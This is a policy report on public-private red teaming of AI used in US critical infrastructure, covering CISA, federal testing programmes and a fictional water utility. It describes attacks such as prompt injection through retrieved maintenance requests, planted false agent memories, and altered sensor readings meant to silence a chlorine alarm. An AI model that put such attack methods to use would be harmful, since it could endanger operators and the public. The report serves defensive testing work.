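# Public-private red teaming of AI systems in critical infrastructure: how the tests are designed, how often they should run, and what a CISA mandate would require

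## AI in critical infrastructure and what red teaming means

Red teaming means testing a system, or a whole organisation, by acting as its adversary with the owner's permission. Governments and companies have long tested computer networks this way, and they now also test the artificial intelligence (AI) that power grids, water plants, hospitals, banks and transport systems have started to use. The work is public-private because companies own much of the equipment and government agencies hold much of the knowledge about who attacks it and how.

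### Infrastructure and its control layers

Congress wrote the most cited legal definition of "critical infrastructure" in 2001: systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on national security, the economy or public health. US policy sorts them into 16 sectors. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that a federal department, called a Sector Risk Management Agency (here "sector agency"), is responsible for each sector. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 inside the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates work across the sectors. The companies and public bodies that own or run the equipment are called operators. Their partnership with CISA is voluntary, so it depends largely on their willingness to take part, spend money and admit to embarrassing incidents.

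An operator runs both office IT, which handles email, billing and payroll, and operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. People can get hurt when OT fails. Engineers commonly use the Purdue Model to show the two as a stack of layers, with sensors at the bottom and the business network at the top. The waterworks in the table below is invented, but the layers and the AI uses come from CISA's guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which it wrote with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies.

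| Level | What sits there | In a waterworks | AI uses at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | The gauge in the tank, the pump motor | Readings that train models higher up |
| 1 | Local controllers | A small rugged computer that starts the pump when the tank runs low | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The screen on which staff watch the tank | Early warning of equipment trouble |
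| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The control room and its archive of past readings | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to staff |
| 4–5 | Office and business networks | Planning, billing, email | Language models and agents, analysis of plant and office data together |

Predictive models typically work in levels 0 to 3. Language models typically work in the office layers, sometimes on data copied out of the plant. This placement gives some protection because a chatbot in the planning office isn't connected to the pump, but the protection weakens when the staff who control the pump act on the chatbot's output.

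### Four kinds of AI in use

Federal law defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. This covers simple demand-forecasting tools as well as the newest agents. US agencies now call all such systems "Super Intelligence" under the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which keeps the statutory definition. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that both terms still appear on agency websites.

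The oldest and most common use of AI in critical infrastructure is forecasting and fault detection. A model learns from past readings what demand usually looks like, or how a healthy transformer behaves, and then predicts demand or flags a possible fault. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety, a spokesperson said in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. An attack on such a model could simply stop it from flagging a fault.

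Optimisation software picks a schedule or a setting, and automatic control carries it out without waiting for a person. National Grid, a utility that serves part of New York State, has deployed an optimisation system called GridCARE to help free up network capacity for very large new customers. It is used for planning and does not control equipment directly. AI that does control equipment has the shortest path to physical damage, but CISA and its partners document it least. They write only that some modern controllers run small models for jobs such as load balancing, and they name no plant.

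In 2025 the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, began a pilot of Genie, a language-model assistant that answers questions in plain English. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, both of the grid operator, describe the pilot in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. Owners of power lines and generators file many requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and engineers must check every one because a wrong entry can cause problems in real time. Genie looks for anomalies in new requests, identifies which parts of the grid they affect and recommends next steps. It does this by retrieval, which means it searches past requests and operating procedures and adds the passages it finds to the question given to the language model. Operators make the final decision.

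Retrieval makes the answers easier to check, but it also means that anybody who can get text into a maintenance request can get it to the model. If that text contains instructions and the model follows them as though its user had typed them, that is a prompt injection, one of several classes of attack that a red team might try. The California pilot has produced no public report of such an attack, but its design makes prompt injection an obvious thing to test for. Red teams should also test suppliers' assurances. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has built an assistant that explains grid alarms, and a slide in EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) states that guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented answers. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan claim only that retrieval mitigates them. A few days of hostile questioning could be enough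 to disprove the stronger claim.

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps by using other software, with limited human direction. The line between agents and assistants is blurry. The assistant Genie, for example, is a suite of agents with separate jobs, according to Latitude Media, an energy-technology news outlet. Hawaiian Electric took an AI agent from concept to production in two weeks, according to Databricks, a data-platform company with an interest in the claim. Databricks expects utilities to start with agents that need human approval for every recommendation, then move to agents that handle routine decisions and flag unusual ones, and finally to agents that operate autonomously within set limits. Each stage would remove a check that an attacker currently has to get past.

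In EPRI's experimental tool for grid studies, for example, an engineer states an objective, the tool drafts a scope of work for approval, and a swarm of agents then runs the simulations. The agents store lessons from their work and use them in later work. This is convenient for the engineer, but a single planted false lesson could distort studies for months.

All of these cases come from electricity, and even there the authorities are still finding out where AI is used. On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations, citing hallucinations, misconfiguration and cyberattacks among the risks. Red teams need such a list because they can't test systems they don't know about. Poor records are another problem. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026)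 said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. If that is right, most would also struggle to tell a successful attack from an ordinary bad answer.

### Testing and oversight in the 2025 guidance

The nine agencies behind the December 2025 guidance come from seven countries: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They organised their advice under four principles:

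1. Understand AI: its particular risks, how developers should build it securely, and what staff need to learn.
2. Consider AI use in the OT domain: whether there is a business case at all, whether an established tool would do the job, and what happens to the plant's data.
3. Establish governance and assurance: who is responsible for what, and how the operator tests the system.
4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that the plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual control when the AI misbehaves.

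All of it is voluntary.

The agencies recommend that operators test AI in stages, starting on infrastructure built for testing, where crude simulations allow quick repeats. As the system matures, operators can move to more realistic equipment outside production, including real hardware connected to the simulation. Virtual controllers can speed up this work when operators don't need to model physical effects. The AI should enter production for further testing only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, a term the agencies do not define. Operators can also work with their suppliers to learn what the suppliers tested and on which versions of the surrounding software.

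The agencies' voluntary guidance mentions red teaming in only one line, in an example about monitoring a maintenance-prediction system that can read plant data but not change anything. The line recommends "regularly" evaluating the AI to find vulnerabilities and test resilience. The agencies leave the operator to decide how often to test, who does the testing, what method to use, and what counts as a pass. That is reasonable in voluntary advice but would be unworkable in a legal requirement.

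The agencies write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise operators to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop. Where the AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's existing change-management process. Where it acts on equipment directly, the agencies urge caution, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI updates the control logic itself, they want human intervention to be triggered by safety thresholds, readings from a second sensor or changes in the state of the plant.

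The human in the loop, who approves the AI's recommendations, is a safeguard that can fail. The same agencies warn that false alarms tire and distract staff, and that people who rely on AI miss what it misses and lose the skill of running the plant by hand. If testers stop at the model's output and assume that a sensible engineer would have caught the error, they skip one of the parts that most need testing.

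A worked example in the guidance shows what an adversarial view adds. A hypothetical operator considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and hopes to cut downtime by 25 percent. The assessment lists one risk, that bad predictions will lead to equipment being replaced too early. This is a reasonable concern about accidental error, but an attacker trying to damage the generator would aim for the opposite error and make the model classify the generator as healthy until it breaks.

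### Red teaming and its neighbours

People use "red teaming" loosely for several activities, which are used to answer different questions. Suppose a utility has an assistant that checks maintenance requests, much as the Californian one does.

In a model evaluation, testers give the AI a prepared set of tasks, usually away from the plant, and score the results. They might measure how often it misreads a request, with no adversary involved, or how often it obeys a planted instruction. In a penetration test, testers search within set limits for exploitable technical flaws, for instance in the server that hosts the assistant, and list what they find. They do not usually check whether the utility's defenders noticed them. In a tabletop exercise, managers and control-room staff talk through an imagined incident without attacking any system. They might suppose that the assistant has approved a false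 request, then discuss who would notice and whom that person would call.

A red team starts from an attacker's goal. Here the goal might be to get two power lines approved for shutdown on the same afternoon when the grid can spare only one. The team pursues that goal by any route the utility has agreed to, such as a stolen password, a flaw in the server, or an instruction hidden in a request. Most of the staff do not know about the test. The utility learns whether its software, procedures and people would together have stopped a real attempt, and at what point.

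In the older meaning of red teaming, the target is an organisation, and this is roughly what CISA's long-standing red-team service tests. As language models spread, the term also came to mean probing a model, often through typed prompts, to draw out wrong, dangerous or forbidden behaviour. The two kinds of test require different skills and produce different results. Someone probing a model might discover that an AI assistant obeys one hidden instruction in twenty, but not whether the shift engineer would stop an obeyed instruction from taking effect. A traditional red team would test the shift engineer's response, but might leave the assistant untested because nobody on the team knows how to attack one. An operator that uses AI in its decisions needs both kinds of test, preferably combined in a single scenario.

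Red teaming of AI deals with attacks on AI systems. Attacks that criminals carry out using AI are a separate problem, and they may hit a plant that uses no AI. AI can also do harm without an attacker, as when a model grows less accurate because the plant has changed since the model was trained. Testers can look for all three problems, but they learn little about the others from a good result on one.

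### CISA's case that AI is ordinary software

CISA took a position on the newer meaning in 2024, when Jonathan Spring, its deputy chief AI officer, and the adviser Divjot Singh Bawa defined AI red teaming as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". They argue in *AI Red Teaming* that it is one part of the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, and that this wider process belongs within the testing regime software engineers have used for more than four decades.

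The definition is broader than the usual one because it does not mention an adversary, so an outside laboratory that measured a model's error rate could say it had red-teamed the model. It is also narrower because it requires a third party, which excludes an operator's own attack team, however good. These differences hardly matter in a blog post, but if a rule requiring operators to red-team their AI used this definition, they would affect who had complied.

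Spring and Bawa offer three arguments that AI is not a special case. The first, about safety, is that software has been hurting people for a long time, so AI's ability to do so doesn't mean it needs its own kind of evaluation. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a cancer radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order, often unpredictably.

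They next argue that AI, like a car's automatic braking, has to cope with situations its designers did not foresee. The brakes must handle slick roads, unexpected pedestrians and a driver who follows too closely. To make such systems reliable, engineers already model the system, estimate how likely outside events are, choose a safety margin and test whether the real thing matches the design.

Finally, testers often have to run an AI system many times before it misbehaves, and a small change in its set-up can completely alter its output. Spring and Bawa answer that ordinary software is unpredictable too. Some flaws, such as race conditions, appear only on some runs. In 2021, changing one or a few bytes of network input could give an attacker total control of machines running NGINX, a popular web server. They also cite Rice's theorem, a computer science result that they summarise as meaning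 that nobody can prove any non-trivial property of computer programs in general ahead of time.

This last argument is the weakest. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that would settle such questions for every possible program. It has nothing to do with randomness, and engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves correctly, as they sometimes do for safety-critical code. The NGINX example is better, but it shows that software can be fragile, which few people dispute.

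The strongest reply to Spring and Bawa is that flaws in AI systems are harder to fix than flaws in conventional software. Once somebody finds a flaw like the one in NGINX, programmers can correct the faulty code and send out an update, and a tester can replay the attack to confirm that it no longer works. A learned behaviour has no single faulty line to patch, because the system picked it up from data "without being explicitly programmed", as CISA and its partners put it a year later. They add that the difficulty of understanding a model's decisions makes errors hard to diagnose and correct. If the maintenance assistant obeys a hidden instruction, its owner can retrain the model or filter what it reads. Either step may make the attack succeed less often, but a differently worded instruction could still work, and retraining can disturb behaviour that was fine before.

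Spring and Bawa note that race conditions are hard to reproduce and that it can be difficult to identify which lines of code to change. Still, those lines exist, and a programmer can eliminate the error by putting the operations in the right order. The operator of a language model can rarely eliminate an error so completely.

CISA's view is partly right even here, because the best fix is often in ordinary code outside the model. If the assistant has no permission to approve a request, no wording will make it approve one, and a tester can verify that with conventional tests. CISA's broader point about organisation is also sound. Operators already have contracts, permissions, reporting lines and people for security testing, and a parallel set for AI would waste money and leave a gap between the two.

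Problems arise when an operator also uses the old rule for closing a finding, which is to replay the attack once after the fix and check that it fails. For the NGINX flaw, that is decent evidence that the update worked. But if an assistant obeyed a planted instruction in one try out of twenty before the repair, it would pass a single replay 95% of the time even if the repair had done nothing.

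## Who runs the tests in the United States and where findings go

An operator that wants more than a single replay needs testers with the time and skill to attack its AI repeatedly. In the United States, it can request testers from the government or hire them, and some Texas water utilities can now get them free from technology companies. All of these testers work by invitation. Most of the federal effort, however, goes into testing AI models before companies release them and finding flaws in ordinary software.

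| Who tests | What they test | Who can refuse | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's assessment teams | An operator's networks, with any AI in scope | The operator, which has to ask for the test | The operator, and occasionally the public in an advisory that leaves out its name |
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre | AI models | The developer, before release | The government and the developer |
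| The National Security Agency (NSA), Treasury and CISA, under a June 2026 executive order | How well AI models can carry out cyberattacks | The developer, before release | The government, which shares them with developers "as appropriate" |
| Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse | Software of any kind, scanned with AI | Any company, since taking part is voluntary | Participants first, others at a time nobody has announced |
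| Private security firms | Whatever the contract allows | The operator | The operator |
| Volunteer companies in Texas | Water utilities' defences | The utility | The utility, with lessons for the White House |

### CISA's assessments

CISA tests operators only when they ask, and *Critical Infrastructure Assessments* calls the work "nonregulatory". CISA can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to a private power company.

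CISA's shorter cyber test, the Risk and Vulnerability Assessment, is close to a penetration test. After the operator signs the paperwork and agrees to the scope, CISA spends a week testing from outside the network and a week testing from inside. It briefs the operator on its first findings, delivers a final report within 10 days and follows up on repairs.

A red-team assessment takes much longer. *Red Team Assessment*, an older fact sheet from the federal assessment programme then called NCATS, allows 90 days for the attack itself. The operator first appoints a trusted agent, someone inside the organisation who knows about the test. The team then gathers information, imitates a skilled and patient attacker, and sets off "measurable events", actions that defenders should notice if they are alert. Afterwards it briefs the executives and trains the technical staff.

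Spring and Bawa wrote in November 2024 that CISA's security evaluations, including red teaming, cover AI systems. Partners had already begun to request penetration tests of language models, and CISA expected more requests. But a red team may not attack every system in scope. A team trying to reach the pump controls will take the easiest route, and if that is a stolen password, it may never touch the AI assistant. An operator that wants its assistant tested should therefore set a goal that requires the team to go through it, such as getting a false maintenance request approved.

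The report goes to the operator. CISA sometimes publishes the lessons without naming the organisation, as it did in an advisory released "in coordination with the assessed organization" (CISA, 2024). *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes another, published in August 2026, about two organisations. These advisories are useful but few, so a utility with the same weakness as a tested one might not hear about it for months, if at all.

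### How many tests CISA can run

The assessments are free for operators, so there is a queue. CISA warns that availability is limited and says it keeps reordering the queue so that no sector takes a disproportionate share.

CISA has also lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The president's budget for the following year proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 full-time staff. Axios describes the staff cut as another quarter of the workforce, which implies a baseline of roughly 3,000 posts. The acting director told employees that CISA also plans to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles. If both plans went ahead, the hiring would replace about 40% of the posts cut.

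CISA ended red-team contracts in 2025, saying it had found efficiencies and duplicated effort (FedTech, 2025). It is also retiring some assessments in which its staff examined an operator's resilience, ransomware preparedness and incident response. Operators are supposed to use its published performance goals instead. Critics quoted by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, say that a list of goals doesn't give individual guidance and that small operators may struggle to afford comparable help.

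CISA may also lack the expertise to run these tests. As of May 2026, Axios reported, the agency had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025. It also missed the first round of government access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials that spring. In September its acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters he wanted staff who "can pivot from day to day". *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) linked that preference to limited resources. Generalists make sense for a small agency, but red teaming a language model inside a control room requires people who understand language models and control rooms, and CISA now has fewer experts in both fields.

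The length of a test sets a rough limit on how many CISA can run. If the old 90-day figure still holds, one red team working continuously could finish four assessments a year. Texas alone has more than 7,400 public water systems, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*. Testing each of them once a decade would take about 185 such teams. With the two-week assessment, the same schedule would still take nearly 30 teams, with no time for travel or writing reports. Many of these water systems are tiny and probably use no AI, so a sensible programme would test far fewer. Even then, CISA could test only a sample, as was true before the cuts. Axios notes that some experts doubted how well the agency was securing infrastructure even when it was fully staffed.

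Operators that can afford red teaming hire private firms to do it. The operator sets the scope, owns the report and decides who else sees it, so other operators with the same AI product may not learn what the test found.

### The Texas water pilot

In a Texas pilot called Project Watershed 250, technology companies volunteer their services to water utilities. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Texas Cyber Command, a state agency created in 2025, launched the pilot on 31 August 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at the launch that the services include red teaming, system hardening and AI tools for the utilities' defenders (CyberScoop, *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*). Governor Greg Abbott cited an Iranian-backed attack on 30 water systems across 12 states, and said many rural providers can't pay for their own protection.

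Thirteen companies are taking part in the pilot, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the industrial security firm Dragos, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency are federal partners. Axios and CyberScoop say the pilot will last six months, which would take it to the end of February 2027, but Cybersecurity Dive described it as a 60-day pilot.

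Texas Cyber Command says the offer includes hands-on help with repairs. That matters for a rural waterworks, which may have nobody to act on a list of vulnerabilities. The announcement doesn't give the number of utilities that will get this help.

The main criticism is about money. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) reports that the companies volunteer their services and the pilot has no significant budget. Cairncross, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, rejects handing utilities money and expecting them to find their own solutions. He argues that earlier administrations failed by announcing plans for all 50 states at once, and that it is better to find something that works in one state and then expand it. This is a good argument for starting small, but a small trial can have a budget too. Without one, a company can leave if it loses interest, and a utility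 can't count on the testers coming back after the pilot to check whether the repairs worked.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill in Congress, takes the other approach. It would have CISA run a pilot that gives operators free use of AI models, plus technical help, to find and fix their vulnerabilities. The bill would authorise $100 million from 2027 to 2031 and favour small, rural, nonprofit and publicly owned operators. Congress would still have to provide the money separately, and CISA, which has just lost a third of its staff, would have to take on the extra work.

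Both schemes treat AI mainly as a tool for defenders. Public descriptions of the Texas pilot mention red teaming of utilities' "current defenses". Those could include AI systems that utilities already use, but nobody has confirmed this. The pilot may also leave utilities with new AI tools from the companies that tested their defenses. Someone with no stake in selling those tools should also test them.

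### CAISSI, TRAINS and the national laboratories

CAISSI tests AI models. It opened as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it later took its present name. According to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, the centre has voluntary agreements with the leading AI developers and a mandate to lead evaluations of abilities that matter for national security, including cyberattack and biology. It has also evaluated foreign models, such as DeepSeek V4 from China. A developer can refuse to hand over an unreleased model, but the centre doesn't need the developer's consent to test a model that anyone can download.

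In November 2024 the centre began chairing the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and included the NSA, CISA and ten national laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists their tasks as developing new evaluation methods together, assessing national security risks and running joint red-teaming exercises. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include critical infrastructure and nuclear, chemical and biological security.

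The national laboratories have secure buildings, supercomputers and scientists. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia can host classified evaluations, and all 17 laboratories can take work from other agencies and clients. A presidential memorandum that accompanied the June 2026 executive order also gives the Energy Department a role in commissioning an AI "test range" for national security uses. Under the same memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center is to partner with willing companies, which could include joint red-team exercises. Horizon considers the laboratories a plausible home for some of CAISI's work if the centre is weakened.

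All this helps a utility only indirectly. Much of the testing is meant to show whether a model could help someone attack a power grid. But a utility that has built a maintenance assistant on the same model needs to know whether an outsider can make the assistant act in ways it shouldn't. The answer depends on which documents the assistant reads, what permissions it has and who checks its output, and the model's developer may know none of these. NIST also does not describe how the taskforce's results would reach operators.

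### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The full text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a testing arrangement for the most capable models. It works in four steps:

1. The agencies measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" on a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests.
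2. The director of the NSA consults other officials, including CISA's director, and decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

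The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which can come before a public release. Developers can decline to take part, and by its own terms the order cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because published tests would give attackers ideas, and developers could train their models to do well, or badly, on them. But secrecy also means that a utility choosing between two models can't see how either one scored. Even if it could, the scores would only show how good each model is at hacking, not how easily an attacker could hack a product built on it.

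OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the testing, Horizon reports, but the order lets the NSA decide and gives the Commerce Department's standards agency, which includes CAISI, only a consulting role. CISA shares responsibility for the benchmark. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes CISA as "in tatters" and says the administration has forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. If that is right, most of the work will probably fall to the NSA, an intelligence agency that does not usually help local water companies.

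The order told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Small operators like these could use the tools to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker does.

### How a finding travels through Gold Eagle

The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the military. It is meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's software scans, confirm the flaws they find and get patches to the operators that need them most urgently.

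Suppose an AI model scanning code finds a flaw in the software behind a waterworks' control screen. The report goes to Gold Eagle, which uses AI to sort it, compare it with other reports and judge its priority. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), Gold Eagle then sends selected reports to an existing system called VINCE. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University runs VINCE, and CISA already uses it for its own disclosure programme. The coordinators use VINCE to put the finder in touch with the software's maker. The maker writes a patch, and the waterworks installs it.

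The later part of this route is well tested. The CERT Coordination Center has handled such disclosures since 1988 and moved them from email to its VINCE platform in 2020. The center and CISA already share a method that ranks flaws by urgency instead of giving each a numerical score. The early part is new, and it has to handle however many flaws AI can find.

Much about that front end isn't public. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown at the end of July, reported that the White House had not named the AI developers, software makers or operators taking part, or explained how they choose which software to test. The White House also had not said how long participants may keep a finding to themselves, whether a software maker may warn its customers in the meantime, or whether anyone commits to writing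 or installing patches. K&L Gates added that there was no guidance on how to join or how Gold Eagle sets priorities. The White House said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities, but it gave no count of flaws received or fixed.

For operators, the missing commitment to repair is probably the most serious of these. A waterworks may have to stop a pump to install a patch, so it can't always do so right away, and Mayer Brown lists the difficulty of patching equipment in the field among the problems the announcement doesn't address. If a clearinghouse speeds up discovery but not repair, more people could know about unpatched flaws for longer.

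Gold Eagle is also poorly suited to some AI findings. If a maintenance assistant follows hidden instructions, there may be no patch to distribute, and the right repair may differ between utilities. The order covers "software vulnerabilities", which would include such a finding under CISA's position that AI is software, but nobody has said publicly what Gold Eagle would do with it.

An operator might also hesitate for legal reasons. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share threat information with the government from liability and antitrust claims, exempts the information from public-records requests and preserves legal privilege, provided the companies meet its conditions. K&L Gates warns that companies shouldn't assume a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the government. Outside researchers who report flaws have less protection.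 The Justice Department has a policy against prosecuting good-faith research, but a later administration could withdraw it, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

A separate AI information-sharing centre might eventually give operators a better place to send AI findings. The White House ordered one in 2025. But in February 2026 Andersen, then CISA's cybersecurity chief, described only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

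### Two exercises on paper

CISA has practised handling AI incidents through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its partnership with technology and security companies. In June 2024 more than 50 AI experts from government and industry met at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, for what CISA called the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. For four hours they talked through a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. A JCDC official told CyberScoop that part of the aim was to agree on vocabulary and build a shared understanding with AI companies new to the field.

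A second exercise brought in operators that were adding AI to their own systems. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the participants tried out a draft playbook for handling AI incidents together. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025.

Both exercises tested coordination. Neither included an attack on an AI system, so they produced no evidence about whether any AI system can resist one. They weren't meant to, but this is easy to forget when officials cite them as AI security exercises. They could show whether a utility knows whom to call after its assistant has approved a false request, but not whether the utility would notice that the request was false.

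A participant who writes as josephtlucas praised the way CISA ran the first exercise in *Thoughts* and wanted more of them, but thought it addressed the wrong problem. He argued that "information sharing" is too broad, because a cloud provider, a security vendor and a government department hold different information and face different risks, and a large group is likely to include companies that are one another's customers, suppliers and competitors. The organisers assumed that companies lacked a channel for sharing, but he suspected that many see more risk than benefit in using one. If he is right, a playbook that describes the channels more clearly won't change much, and the government would do better to find out what each company stands to lose by sharing.

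### The September accord and the task force

Private auditors are about to join the testers. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The White House set deadlines for it on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors up to a month before the standards are settled. These companies supply models and chips, and the operators that use their products have made no such commitments.

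The president announced the task force on 4 October. Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure organisations, AI companies and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day window that should close in mid-February 2027. Its members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of its three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

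A month after the task force was announced, officials were still leaving CISA out of their public discussions of it, and experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with operators as a result, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. CISA may be helping in private, but its public absence matters because operators have dealt with the agency for years. One industry source had already told Axios in the spring that companies no longer knew with whom to share threat intelligence, and adding another federal body makes that harder to work out.

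The task force has at least discussed the reluctance that josephtlucas described. On 12 November its members considered how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). They also discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. The 2015 information-sharing law first lapsed in September 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, and the law is due to expire again in December 2026. If it does, an operator whose red team finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used AI product will have less legal protection when warning the government or other operators.

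## Choosing what to attack

Whoever does the testing, the operator has to decide what they attack. A plant's AI tools may read hundreds of inputs, which allows far more attacks than anybody could try in a few weeks. It is better to start from the physical harm and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it than to try a list of known AI attacks, because a tester using such a list could spend days getting a chatbot to produce offensive language and learn nothing about the safety of the plant.

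### A fictional water utility

The water utility in the town of Larkmere shows how this works. The town and everything about the utility are invented, so nobody should use its figures as real safety limits.

Larkmere takes water from a river and adds chlorine to kill germs. Some of the chlorine reacts with material in the water. The rest, called the residual, protects the water on its way through the pipes. The utility aims for a residual of 1.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L) and accepts anything from 0.5 to 3.0.

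A learned controller reads flow, temperature, clarity and residual chlorine, and adjusts the dosing pump every minute. It comes with a learned alarm that compares the current dose with the dose that similar water needed in the past. Larkmere also has a language-model agent that reads maintenance tickets, manuals and supplier notices and proposes settings, such as a correction for a chlorine meter that reads too low. A shift operator approves or rejects each proposal on a screen.

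Two safeguards use no AI. The pump is too small to push the residual above 3.0 mg/L, and a technician tests a water sample by hand every eight hours.

### From harm to scenarios

The first step is to describe the harm precisely enough that everyone would agree on whether it had happened. "A cyberattack on our AI" is too vague. Larkmere's engineers define the harm as water with a residual below 0.5 mg/L leaving the plant for more than two hours.

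Next, they trace which AI outputs could contribute to that harm. The controller could set the dose too low. The agent could propose a wrong meter correction or a lower target. The alarm could stay silent, which is easy to overlook because silence doesn't look like an output. The engineers then check which ordinary safeguards would interrupt the harm. The hand test would detect underdosed water, but possibly not for eight hours, so it doesn't rule out the two-hour harm. The pump's size rules out overdosing, which an engineer can confirm in an afternoon, so the red team can spend its time elsewhere.

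Then they list everyone who can influence what the AI reads, including people who have no idea that they can.

| Input | What it affects | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Live sensor readings | The dose and the alarm | Instrument technicians, intruders on the plant network, a meter's maker if it has remote access |
| Archived readings | The next version of the controller and alarm | Archive administrators, the contractor who prepares training data |
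| Maintenance tickets | The agent's proposals | Staff, contractors, anyone who can email the ticket desk |
| Manuals and supplier notices | The agent's proposals | Suppliers, and anyone who can imitate them |
| Software and model updates | All of Larkmere's AI | The AI supplier, and anyone who breaks into its systems |

Finally, they choose scenarios. A good scenario starts from access that a real attacker could plausibly get, ends in the stated harm, and doesn't depend on the failure of a safeguard that the engineers have already shown to be solid. The test's result should also be able to change a decision. The test is a waste of time if Larkmere would keep the agent whatever the testers found and has no money for repairs.

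Simulation can help narrow the choice. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) used a program to feed false values to an AI that manages congestion on a small simulated power grid, and mapped where on the grid they did the most damage. Larkmere could simulate false readings from its own sensors in the same way before paying a red team. Lists of known attacks can also help find gaps at this stage. CISA and its partners recommend ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the research organisation MITRE.

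### Altered sensor readings

Suppose an attacker can change some of the readings that reach the controller. Let *x* be the true readings and *d* the change, so that the AI receives *x* + *d*. The alarm turns what it receives into a score *s* and sounds when the score reaches a threshold *τ*. The tester looks for a change *d* that meets three conditions:

1. It is small and feasible: it alters only readings within the attacker's reach, and none of them by more than a set limit *ε*.
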